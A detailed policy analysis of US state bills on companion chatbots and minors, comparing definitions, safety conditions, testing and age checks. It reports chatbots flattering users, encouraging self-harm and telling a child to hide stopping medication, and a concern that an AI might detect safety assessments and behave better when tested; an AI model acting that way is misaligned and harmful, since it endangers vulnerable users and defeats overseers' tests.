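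Amendments on 5 September replaced the definition with New York's three-part one and dropped the wider range of products, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025). The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), excluded systems that businesses use solely for customer service, or solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. It also excluded systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. CCIA therefore got its exclusion for customer service but not a general one for chatbots with a specific task, so an algebra tutoring chatbot would have been excluded only if tutoring counted as technical assistance.

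Wisconsin's definition matches the California bill's almost word for word. The bills also share the 1 January 2027 date, the $25,000 sum and, with small changes, the six safety conditions. California's three exclusions are therefore a reasonable guess at Wisconsin's exceptions, although the drafters could have changed them.

Wisconsin's drafters changed California's definition of an operator. California's bill covered anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users, expressly including state and local government agencies. Wisconsin's also covered anyone who creates or controls one. A public school that gave its pupils a covered chatbot might have been held responsible under either bill, but only California's text makes clear that public bodies were included.

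Marshall's examples had also come up in California, where Chamber of Progress was among the registered opponents of AB 1064. A coalition led by CCIA warned that the state's students would lose "customized tutors" and "foreign language education tools". According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the coalition blamed the combination of a broad definition, broad prohibitions, high penalties and a private right of action, which would let injured people sue.

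Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, after the Senate had passed it 31 to 6 and the Assembly 60 to 8. He supported the bill's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents have to learn to use AI safely, including how to judge its answers, and cannot do so if the law keeps them away from it. He pointed to SB 243, a bill with lighter duties that he had just signed, and promised to work on another bill the next year.

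Newsom objected to what would happen to the products the definition covered. He did not call the definition vague or ask for a narrower one. The bill's supporters did not dispute that it covered general assistants. The legislative analysis says the definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships" and gives as an example the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used. To address a governor's or legislature's fear of banning ChatGPT for teenagers, a drafter can either narrow the definition or lower the safety standard to one that a general assistant can meet. Wisconsin's drafters copied both the definition and the standard from a bill that had failed because it combined them.

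One industry group later weakened the industry's complaint that the three-part definition is unworkable. CalBroadband, which represents California's cable and broadband companies, joined CCIA's September 2025 letter calling the definition "so vague as to be unadministrable". In April 2026, CalBroadband opposed a different California bill because it considered that bill's definition, taken from SB 243, too broad, and it recommended New York's instead. It argued that New York's emphasis on personal dialogue and unprompted emotional engagement "helps differentiate higher-risk AI companions from standard productivity or information tools", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026).

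The two positions do not quite contradict each other. CalBroadband's proposed text added a requirement that the company have "designed, marketed, or optimized" the chatbot to simulate a relationship, and the 2026 bill required operators to warn users in crisis and pause conversations, not to keep children out. Still, a legislator who is told that the three-part definition is hopelessly vague can reply that one of its critics has since proposed it as the clearer option.

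Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2026 with AB 2023, written with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. In June, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it.

### Broader definitions

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human characteristics and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), excludes customer service bots, characters in video games and stand-alone voice assistants, among others. A general assistant is more likely to be covered by SB 243 than by AB 965, because it only has to be capable of the behaviour, even if it never asks an emotional question.

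An operator can apply this test before releasing a product by trying out the chatbot. But the phrase "social needs" is broad, since many chatbots could meet such needs for somebody. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* uses nearly the same words. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argued that the Illinois bill would classify a productivity application as an "AI companion" merely because it learns a user's work preferences. Under the amendment's wording, that would be wrong, because the application would also have to be capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship. A friendly assistant inside the same application would be harder to classify.

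Some bills define chatbots without referring to companionship. Proposals in Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts cover any automated system that simulates conversation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which notes that this may include older customer-service tools that follow a fixed script. Bills in Maine, New York, Nebraska and elsewhere also require that the system use AI, but make no exclusions. An Iowa proposal covers systems that accept open-ended input and compose replies not written in advance. This definition fits modern chatbots well and excludes scripted ones, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as a relationship.

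A definition that broad suits a rule that every chatbot should follow. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) took this approach in *People First Chatbot Bill*, a model law for chatbots generally that takes its language as far as possible from existing laws and bills. They work for the advocacy groups Consumer Federation of America, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. A broad definition certainly covers the maths tutor, so the question becomes whether each duty is reasonable for a tutor. It is reasonable to forbid the tutor to encourage self-harm, but it would not be reasonable to forbid it to remember the pupil.

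Roughly half of the chatbot bills introduced in 2026 were specifically about companion chatbots, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Several used New York's definition, including bills in Washington, Michigan, New Mexico, Virginia and Tennessee. The Virginia and Tennessee versions left out the requirement that unprompted questions be about emotions. This omission makes a large difference because almost any tutor asks unprompted questions, such as "Shall we try another one?" Marshall's objection would have been much stronger in those two states than in Wisconsin.

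### Definitions that popular assistants escape

A definition that is too narrow can leave out the chatbots most teenagers use. A law covering only services sold as companions could satisfy its sponsors and avoid causing trouble for schools but still miss ChatGPT, which is far more popular with teenagers than Character.AI and is the chatbot Adam Raine used.

Definitions based on the company's intention may let a company avoid the rule without changing its product. The definitions in the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill on chatbots and minors, and in bills in Oklahoma, Missouri, Hawaii, Virginia and Florida depend on whether a company designed or marketed the chatbot to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship. A company can say that it designed its assistant for work and study. Its own publicity may contradict this. The California Assembly's privacy committee noted that OpenAI's chief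 executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". But the company could then change its advertising and leave the product as it was. California's AB 1064 tried to prevent this by leaving intention out of its definition, because its findings stated that companion features regularly appear in chatbots "not intended to meet a user's social needs".

Exclusions can have the same effect, and their scope may depend on a single adverb. AB 1064 excluded systems designed "solely" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which leaves out ChatGPT because people also use it to chat. If the drafter had written "primarily", OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT is mainly a tool for getting things done. It would have had a good case, since far more teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork than for emotional support.

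Bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona cover chatbots open to the general public but exclude developer tools, features embedded in other products, tools limited to a narrow topic, commercial tools, voice assistants and internal systems. Although most of these exclusions make sense individually, together they could mean that the law covers an assistant on its own website but not when the same company builds it into a messaging app or a phone's voice assistant, where a child may be just as likely to use it.

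Google testified for the Nebraska bill, LB 1185, on 9 February 2026, five days after the Wisconsin hearing. Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) also lists the trade group Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber as supporters. The committee advanced the bill with amendments, 8 to 0. Google's support is a good reason to check each exclusion against the products of the companies that favour the bill, though it does not prove that the bill was weak, because companies also back rules that they already follow or that spare them something worse.

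A size threshold creates a different gap by excluding smaller apps. Bills in Utah and Nebraska cover chatbots that respond in a humanlike way, are likely to attract minors and have at least one million monthly users. ChatGPT clearly meets that threshold, but a new app offering simulated girlfriends to a few hundred thousand people does not, even though it may have fewer safeguards and nobody outside the company monitoring it.

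Even SB 243, despite its broad definition, may have a gap of this kind. Its duties fall on the operator of a "companion chatbot platform", which the Assembly privacy committee reads as a platform that makes multiple chatbots available. On that reading, a company that offers only one chatbot could fall outside the law even if the chatbot fits the definition.

AB 965 had a gap because it covered only chatbots with all three features. A chatbot that remembered a girl's troubles, talked to her about them every night and told her that it loved her would have been outside the bill if it never asked an emotional question unprompted. Its operator would have had no duty under the bill to stop it from encouraging her to harm herself. Neither the evidence from trials nor the allegations in the lawsuits suggest that unprompted emotional questions are what make a chatbot dangerous.

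### Rules about features

A legislature can also regulate a feature wherever it occurs, without deciding whether the whole product is a companion. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has drafted a model law that defines "chatbot" broadly and restricts three features: presenting the chatbot as having humanity, sentience, emotions or desires; simulating a personal relationship or emotional attachment, for example by posing as a friend or therapist; and nudging the user to come back for emotional support or companionship. A New York bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, also targets features.

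Under such a rule, a company could keep a maths tutor that remembers and encourages pupils, and would only have to stop it from claiming to miss them over the holidays. Public Citizen's list also fits the experimental evidence better than AB 965's three elements do, because it targets the warm, humanlike manner that increased attachment in the British trial.

But the list would also cover some harmless uses. A chatbot represents itself as human when it plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class or a waiter for a pupil practising French. Drafters could exempt roles that the user or teacher has asked for and that the chatbot drops on request. The exemption would have to exclude romantic roles and friendships, or the company behind every character app would claim it.

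Feature rules can also be vague. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, asked for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements based on concrete product features" in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), its testimony on a bill that used New York's definition. A ban on messages inviting a child back for companionship comes close to that standard, because an inspector can look for the messages. But deciding whether a chatbot simulates an emotional attachment takes as much judgement as applying anything in AB 965.

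A bill can also use two definitions. Bills that follow the GUARD Act usually pair a broad definition of a chatbot with a narrower one of a companion. According to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions*, the GUARD Act as amended would keep minors away from "AI companions" that simulate a sustained relationship with responses suggesting affection, and would separately penalise AI chatbots that encourage self-harm or suicide.

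If AB 965 had been built this way, its condition on self-harm could have applied to every generative chatbot open to children, and its restrictions on relationships only to companions. Mistakes in deciding which chatbots are companions would then have mattered less. A language-practice bot wrongly classed as a companion might have had to limit some of its conversation. The bill would still have barred a companion that was wrongly left out of the category from encouraging a child's suicide.

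## Setting what a chatbot must not do with a child

Under AB 965, an operator could have offered a companion chatbot to children only if safety measures left it "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct. A tester could check for some of these by reading transcripts, but others depend on a company's motives or on what counts as true. The "not foreseeably capable" standard causes more difficulty than anything on the list, because every chatbot built on a language model will occasionally give a reply its developer tried to prevent. A court that read the standard literally might have found that no such product met it.

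### The six conditions

The wording discussed here comes from the official analysis of SB 939 that BillTrack50 reproduces. The amendment that Franklin and Joers offered on 5 February may have changed this wording in the Assembly bill. A later California statute, SB 1119, covers much of the same conduct in different words. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's summary named after the statute's short title, reports that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 and that most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

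AB 965's condition on self-harm forbade a chatbot to encourage a child to engage in self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating. A tester would send the kind of messages a teenager in trouble might write, and look for replies that approve of a dangerous plan or urge the child on. Factual replies are harder to judge than the worst of these, because a chatbot that answers a question about a drug has not plainly encouraged anyone to take it. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods of suicide, and a company could defend some replies of that kind by arguing that they were not "encouraging" self-harm. A drafter who wants to cover them should write "encouraging or assisting".

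Disordered eating is the least clear item in that condition. The industry coalition against California's vetoed AB 1064 argued that a chatbot's weight-loss tips might help most people but encourage someone with an eating disorder, and that the chatbot could not know about the disorder unless the user mentioned it. The objection is fair for a single answer about healthy eating, but much weaker once a girl has told the chatbot that she hasn't eaten for two days. Adam's Law limits the term to disordered eating as defined by "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

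AB 965 would also have barred a chatbot from offering a child mental health services, or from discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult. A tester can easily check for discouragement by posing as a pupil who is thinking of telling her mother about a problem and seeing whether the chatbot supports the idea. What counts as offering a service is less clear. A chatbot might be offering one if it suggests slow breathing before an exam, or if it asks an unhappy boy what is wrong and lets him talk.

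Wisconsin's drafters made this problem worse when they adapted California's wording. AB 1064, in the text that AGORA reproduces, forbade "mental health therapy" without the direct supervision of a licensed or credentialed professional. The Wisconsin analysis refers to "services" and mentions no exception for supervision, so the bill might have prevented a clinician from using a covered chatbot with a teenage patient even while supervising it. An operator's safest course would have been to give a crisis number and end the conversation, which may be the wrong response to a child who refuses to call. Adam's Law forbids a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless federal law regulates it as a medical device, but still allows it to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

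The condition on harm to others covered encouraging a child to hurt people or take part in illegal activity, including creating child sexual abuse material. A tester can pose as a boy who wants revenge on a classmate and check whether the chatbot calms him down or helps him plan. But "illegal activity" ranges from armed robbery to skipping school, and a company facing a large penalty has to consider the whole range. Adam's Law drops the phrase and refers to physical or severe emotional harm to others.

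The condition on sexual content is probably the easiest of the six to test. AB 965 forbade a chatbot to depict or describe sexually explicit conduct to a child, or to ask a child for such material. The difficult cases, sex education and literature, depend on how the bill defined "sexually explicit conduct". AB 1064 had used the phrase "erotic or sexually explicit interactions", which would cover a suggestive role-play that never becomes graphic, while Wisconsin's wording arguably would not. None of the six conditions forbade a chatbot to tell a fourteen-year-old that it was in love with her, although such a romance is central to Megan Garcia's lawsuit. Adam's Law expressly forbids simulating romantic interest in a child.

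The condition on validation barred a chatbot from putting a child's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. It targets sycophancy, which, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, made adults more certain that they were right. A tester can ask factual questions neutrally, ask them again while posing as a child who confidently states a wrong answer, and count how often the chatbot's answer changes. This test works for arithmetic and history, but not for questions such as whether a friend behaved unfairly.

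Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported critics' objection that this clause would force companies and regulators to decide what is factual. In the coalition's two examples, which appear in the California Legislature's analysis of the veto, a seven-year-old asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real and a child asks whether a sick parent will die. The Santa example supports the objection, since a chatbot that says yes puts the child's belief ahead of accuracy. The example of the sick parent is weaker, because a gentle answer that avoids a prognosis does not validate any belief of the child's. Deleting "factual accuracy" and keeping "the child's safety" would solve the problem, but it would also allow a chatbot to agree with a pupil's harmless mistakes.

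California's legislators moved towards a rule about how a chatbot replies instead. An April 2026 version of AB 2023, the Assembly bill that ran parallel to SB 1119, banned "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined them by their likely effect on the user's autonomy. Adam's Law as enacted refers to excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". People reading the same transcript might disagree about whether praise is disproportionate, but they could judge it without knowing the company's intentions.

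Wisconsin's remaining condition forbade a chatbot to optimise engagement in a way that overrode the other safety measures. No transcript can prove a violation, so an investigator would need the company's records to learn what its training rewarded and whether staff released a version that kept users talking despite a warning about safety. The condition also adds little to the rest, because if a chatbot is incapable of the other five kinds of conduct, the pursuit of engagement cannot have overridden the measures against them. Adam's Law addresses the same concern with rules about things an inspector can see. A chatbot may not discourage a child from taking breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often, and push notifications are off unless a parent turns them on.

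### Why developers cannot rule out a bad reply

At each step in writing a reply, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks at random among the more likely ones. The same message can therefore get different replies. Developers train the model by adjusting the strengths of a vast number of internal connections, rather than writing a rule for each reply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes this process. Further training for safety makes harmful replies much rarer but doesn't reliably remove the model's ability to produce them. Turning off the randomness would not solve the problem, because children can phrase a message in endless ways and a developer can test only some of them.

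Companies usually add a filter, a separate program that checks messages or replies. Suppose a model produces a harmful reply in one conversation in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful reply in 100. If the two fail independently, a harmful reply gets through in one conversation in 100,000. That assumption is optimistic, because the model and the filter may both miss the same hint. For example, a teenager who writes that everyone will be better off next week has hinted at suicide without using any obvious word.

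Long conversations increase the risk. According to the findings in AB 1064, safeguards work less well over many exchanges, which OpenAI has acknowledged, and when users express distress indirectly. One likely reason length matters is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After several hundred messages, the developer's instructions may be a small part of the text the model works from, and its own earlier replies a large part. If it has agreed with a despairing user for an hour, it is likely to keep agreeing. Researchers from Oxford and two London universities, quoted in the committee's analysis, describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot reinforces a vulnerable person's beliefs and the person's replies push the chatbot further in the same direction.

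Longer conversations would be more likely to include a violation even if safeguards never weakened. If each reply had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule, a conversation with 300 replies would have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one such reply.

Updates can also make a chatbot fail a test it previously passed. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, four days after releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. One user who reported giving up their medication received the reply "I am so proud of you". Because of this risk, Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment before each substantial modification.

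### Tests of deployed chatbots

Campaign groups carried out the best-known tests in 2025. For *Fake Friend*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly and classed 53 percent of 1,200 responses as harmful. They had written the prompts to seek out harmful material, so the figure shows what a determined child could obtain rather than how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

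ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative tested Character.AI for *Darling Please Come Back Soon*, also in 2025, using accounts registered to children. Adult researchers talked to its characters for 50 hours and recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups, which both campaign for stricter rules, decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Even so, a small fraction of that total would be enough to show that the product was foreseeably capable of such conduct.

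Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, told California legislators that in its own tests Meta AI, Character.AI and other chatbots "easily produce" harmful sexual content and dangerous advice, but it gave no rate in that statement. Cheng and colleagues measured one kind of failure, although not with children. According to the committee's analysis, they found that AI-generated answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by users 49 percent more often, on average, than people's answers did. This figure is relative to human advice, so it does not show what share of the answers broke a rule like Wisconsin's.

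*SAFE-Teen* (November 2026) used a more careful design. Clinicians wrote scenarios about adolescents' mental health and specified what the chatbot needed to notice in each one and what support the teenager had. Software played the teenager, and the clinicians varied how much it revealed, whether it accepted an offer of help, and how it reacted when the chatbot refused a request. They also refined the scoring criteria over 11 rounds of discussion and judged whether the simulated replies sounded realistic, without knowing which simulator had written them.

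These variations matter for a law like AB 965 because a chatbot can respond well to an outright statement about suicide and badly to a hint, or can give a crisis number and then offer no other help if the child refuses to call. A test made up of single blunt questions would miss both faults. Simulation also lets a tester run the same scenario thousands of times, although a program imitating a fifteen-year-old may not behave like a real one.

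Reports from families cover some of what tests miss. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about what parents had told them. Their examples included chatbots that claimed to be human and to feel abandoned, and one that told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide it. The attorneys general asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and recalls of products when a company could not stop their dangerous replies. Like the lawsuits, these reports cannot show how often chatbots fail.

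### What companies have changed for minors

By the time Wisconsin's committee met, companies had already changed several of the products at issue. Character.AI, the most obvious target of AB 965, made the largest change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and it did so by 25 November. It acted without a Wisconsin law, though only after several families had sued. But a company can reverse a voluntary decision, and a ban on minors works only if the company can identify them.

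Operators of general assistants continued to allow teenage users but restricted what they could do. The committee's analysis lists the main changes. OpenAI let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory and chat history, and get a notification if its systems detected acute distress. Meta announced daily time limits, summaries of chats for parents, and limits on sensitive topics and on which chatbots teenagers could use. Google tightened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini. Snap blocked drug-related keywords and let parents restrict access to its chatbot, My AI. xAI added a children's mode to Grok with PIN-protected filters.

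These changes help Wisconsin's drafters by showing that companies can treat children differently from adults. But most of them only give parents a control or make harm less likely, which would not meet a standard that a chatbot be incapable of harm. Character.AI's decision would satisfy AB 965 because it takes the chatbot away from children altogether, the outcome Newsom feared when he vetoed AB 1064.

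### Whether a known failure rate is foreseeable

If a chatbot broke one of the six conditions once in 100,000 conversations with children, and children had 200,000 conversations with it every day, it would fail about twice a day, or 730 times a year. These numbers are hypothetical. A smaller service with the same failure rate and 2,000 conversations a day would fail about once every 50 days.

The operator could not predict which conversations would go wrong, but it would know that some would. In negligence law, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Two failures a day in the company's own measurements would make the harm foreseeable under almost any version of that test. On this reading, no current chatbot covered by the definition would comply, however good its safeguards.

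A court could read the phrase more generously and decide that a chatbot is foreseeably capable of something only if that would happen in normal use, so a harmful reply obtained by elaborate trickery would not count. CCIA, expecting the opposite, told Newsom that some users will foreseeably try to escape any restrictions and some children will pose as adults, so developers would withhold their chatbots unless they could verify ages. Operators in Wisconsin would have had one argument that California's text did not offer. The Wisconsin analysis says a chatbot must incorporate "safety measures such that" it is not foreseeably capable of the conduct, which at least directs a court's attention to the measures, although they must still succeed.

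The standard also gives companies a reason not to test their chatbots thoroughly. An operator that does so produces the best evidence against itself, because its own report will contain the failure rate. One that tests very little can argue that it did not expect the problem. A court could respond that a reasonable operator would have tested, but it is harder to prove what a company should have known than what its own records show it knew.

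Testing to the necessary level would be expensive. To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 100,000 conversations, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. A large company could run that many with simulated teenagers, but a person or a program would still have to judge every conversation, and both make mistakes.

A legislature could set a maximum failure rate, but its members would have to vote for a law that tolerates some replies encouraging children to harm themselves. A more practical rule would require operators to test their chatbots against published scenarios and, within a set period, fix any failure they know or should know about. New Hampshire's House chose a standard much more favourable to operators. According to Citizens Count's *SB 263*, it amended a bill so that an operator would be liable only if it had direct knowledge indicating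 that its chatbot was encouraging or facilitating the listed acts with a child. Without a duty to test, that standard gives operators a reason not to look for failures.

### Duties in other states

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, regulates what the operator does more than what the chatbot says. A chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

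An operator can tell whether it has met these requirements, but each one leaves gaps. A child who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes gets no reminder. The clause on sexual content covers images and direct statements, so a written role-play could fall outside it. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress or if the software became better at detecting distress. It also will not include cases in which a chatbot should have made a referral but did not.

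Adam's Law keeps the crisis protocol for all users and replaces SB 243's three duties towards known minors. A drafter copying the law should note that the repeal of those duties apparently takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the new protections on 1 July, so California may have no statute requiring the break reminder for six months.

The core of the bill is a list of 14 chatbot behaviors that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. AB 965 has no equivalent for several of them, including claiming to be sentient or to feel emotion, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and telling the child to hide their use of the chatbot. Like Public Citizen's model law, the list covers a chatbot's humanlike manner as well as harmful content.

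Adam's Law also addresses the weakness of safeguards in long conversations. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memory of earlier conversations into later ones. Operators may allow such memory for users aged 16 and over if they have effective controls to keep safeguards from weakening. If the operator concludes that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, if doing so would not endanger the child, or give the child direct access to a crisis line.

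Audits check whether an operator follows its own policies. Adam's Law requires the first audit by 1 January 2029, or before release for later chatbots, and another every two years. Auditors must describe the operator's tests of its safeguards, but the law sets no maximum failure rate. Companies with revenue under $500 million, including those behind small companion apps, are exempt until 2032. A coalition led by CalChamber objected to an earlier version, arguing that audits under European law are expensive and continual.

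Some child advocates thought the bills were too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), a letter from a centre at the University of San Diego School of Law, opposed both bills as introduced. The institute asked, among other things, that risk assessments consider whether an AI might recognise that it is being assessed and cheat. Such cheating would undermine any law that relies on tests, including AB 965, because a chatbot could behave well for a simulated teenager and worse for a real one.

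An outright ban for minors avoids questions about failure rates. New York enacted one in 2026 for companions on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen's tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. An operator complies by keeping children out, and an investigator needs only to find a child using the product. But a ban also excludes teenagers who benefit from a companion, and some of those kept out will presumably confide in a general assistant instead. Nebraska enacted a narrower law, LB 525, according to the same tracker. It absorbed the bill that Google had supported and protects minors from what Public Citizen calls "extreme harms".

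### Strict results or reasonable care

Supporters of a strict standard compare chatbots with other products for children. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, told California's legislators that cribs and car seats must meet safety standards and that chatbots should too. The operator chooses the model, sees the conversations and profits from the product, while a parent usually sees none of this. Under a reasonable-care rule, a company with a documented protocol, a trained safety team and a clean audit could owe nothing to a child whom its chatbot had urged towards suicide. A strict rule makes the company bear the risk of such harm, and is intended to make it withdraw the product from children if it cannot make the product safe enough.

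The comparison with car seats is imperfect. A car seat must pass a specified crash test, but no regulator requires the manufacturer to prove that no child could foreseeably be hurt in it. The comparison instead supports requiring a published test with a pass mark, which AB 965 did not contain.

Supporters of reasonable care argue that no chatbot can have a perfect record, so a conditional ban that requires one would become a total ban. A strict standard may also make the remaining products worse. A company that fears liability for any reply about self-harm could train its chatbot to refuse the subject, and a girl who asks how to help a suicidal friend would then get no answer. CCIA preferred SB 243 for similar reasons, saying that it set standards for operators without "an overbroad ban on AI products".

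The industry still objected to a softer standard. When California's legislators proposed measures against a list of harmful replies in 2026, CalChamber's coalition complained that the provisions lacked clear standards and that a ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant conversation. It is also unclear what reasonable care requires of a chatbot until regulators or courts have decided some cases.

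The six conditions do not all need the same standard. Encouraging suicide and describing explicit sex to a child are serious, fairly easy to prove from a transcript, and unnecessary to any legitimate product. A legislature could therefore hold operators responsible for each instance unless they had tested for the fault and corrected it promptly. Flattery and emotional reliance are matters of degree, so a duty of reasonable care suits them. Reason Foundation proposed a roughly similar defence for Washington's bill, available to operators that adopt protocols to stop chatbots from claiming to be human and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Wisconsin would have needed a more demanding version, because a company can adopt a protocol without checking whether its chatbot follows it.

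## Finding out which users are children

The official analysis of AB 965 mentions no duty to check users' ages, although critics at the hearing attacked the bill for requiring age verification. The bill's definition of a child would still have put pressure on operators to check, because from 1 January 2027 they could no longer have defended themselves by saying they did not know a user was under 18. Age checks can now identify most minors, but on a large service they also block tens of thousands of adults, who may then have to submit identity documents to regain access.

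### From actual knowledge to a reasonable determination

Until 2027, the bill would have made an operator liable only if it had actual knowledge, not just a suspicion, that a user was a minor. A birth date on the account would normally have provided that knowledge, but a message about a ninth-grade chemistry test might not have, because software handles the conversation and an employee may never read it. An operator could therefore have reduced its risk by not asking users their age.

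After that date, an operator could have relied only on the exception for users it had "reasonably determined" not to be children, in the words of the analysis on BillTrack50. A 15-year-old would have counted as a child even if the operator had never considered her age, and offering her a chatbot that failed the six conditions would have been a violation. The operator could have offered the same chatbot to adults, but it would have had to check every user's age to tell them from children. Alternatively, it could have treated everyone as a child and given them all a chatbot that met the conditions. If a court had held that no chatbot could meet the "not foreseeably capable" standard, an operator that wanted to stay in Wisconsin would have had to check every user's age.

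The exception would also have protected operators. If a sound age check had wrongly identified a 16-year-old as an adult, she would no longer have counted as a child, so the operator would not have broken this law even if its chatbot later encouraged her to harm herself. The analysis does not explain how good the check had to be. If a typed birth date was enough, the 2027 change would have achieved very little, but if operators had to require a document, the critics described the bill correctly. A court would probably have considered which methods were feasible and how much harm a mistake could do, and might have expected a stricter check from an app for simulated romance than from a homework assistant.

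Operators would also have had to work out who lived in Wisconsin. An internet address shows roughly where a device is, which is not always where its owner lives, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make the device appear to be in another state. Some companies would presumably have applied the same checks across the country.

Wisconsin's two-stage rule closely follows the one in California's AB 1064. That bill mirrored SB 976, a 2024 California law on "addictive feeds", according to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1064's veto. SB 976 gave companies more than two years to prepare for the stricter stage and required the state's attorney general to write regulations on age assurance. Wisconsin's AB 965 would have given companies less than a year, and its analysis mentions no regulations. Misjudging a teenager's age also had milder consequences under SB 976, since the company might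 show her a personalised feed without her parents' consent.

AB 963, a social media bill from the same session, expressly required age estimation for all Wisconsin account holders, according to NetChoice (2026).

### Ways of establishing an age

The simplest form of age assurance is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. It collects almost no data, but a child can defeat it by entering an earlier birth year. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account with an adult's age. A declared age is more reliable when it puts the user at a disadvantage, so a person who says they are 14 probably is a child.

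Behavioural prediction uses information the company already has. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists some of the signals ChatGPT's system uses: the age of the account, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use and the owner's stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. The system can move an account to the teenage version even if its owner has given a birth date. Android Authority reported that the system treats users as under 18 when it cannot determine their age. An adult can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

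Predicting users' ages from their activity is convenient because most users never notice it. But a new account has little history to analyse, and an adult who behaves like a pupil, such as a teacher who asks about algebra every afternoon, may be mistaken for one.

Facial age estimation begins with a selfie or a live image. A model trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age, the system compares the estimate with a threshold, and the service receives an answer such as "over 18". The software should then delete the image. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), part of a trial funded by the Australian government, describes these steps and distinguishes age estimation from facial recognition, which tries to identify the person.

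A document check gives an exact age if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. The user photographs a driving licence or passport, and the checker reads the birth date. The checker often also compares the photo on the document with a selfie, to prevent a child from using a parent's document. This method collects the most data, which may include the user's name, address, document number and face. It also blocks adults who have no suitable document.

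An app store can instead check a user's age once and send a signal to each app. Under Wisconsin's AB 962, stores would collect and verify users' age categories and link minors' accounts to a parent's, according to ACLU of Wisconsin's *AB-962/SB-937* (2026). The categories are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or older, as the R Street Institute told legislators in testimony against the bill. A chatbot company would need only the category, while the store would hold the evidence of age. The signal is no more accurate than the store's check, and it doesn't help when a child borrows a parent's phone or opens the chatbot in a web browser.

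### Measured errors in facial estimation

Facial age estimation has the best public test results of these methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs developers' software on large collections of official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated to August 2025) reports results for 33 algorithms. On the same set of visa photographs, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years in NIST's 2014 test to 3.1 years in the original 2024 report.

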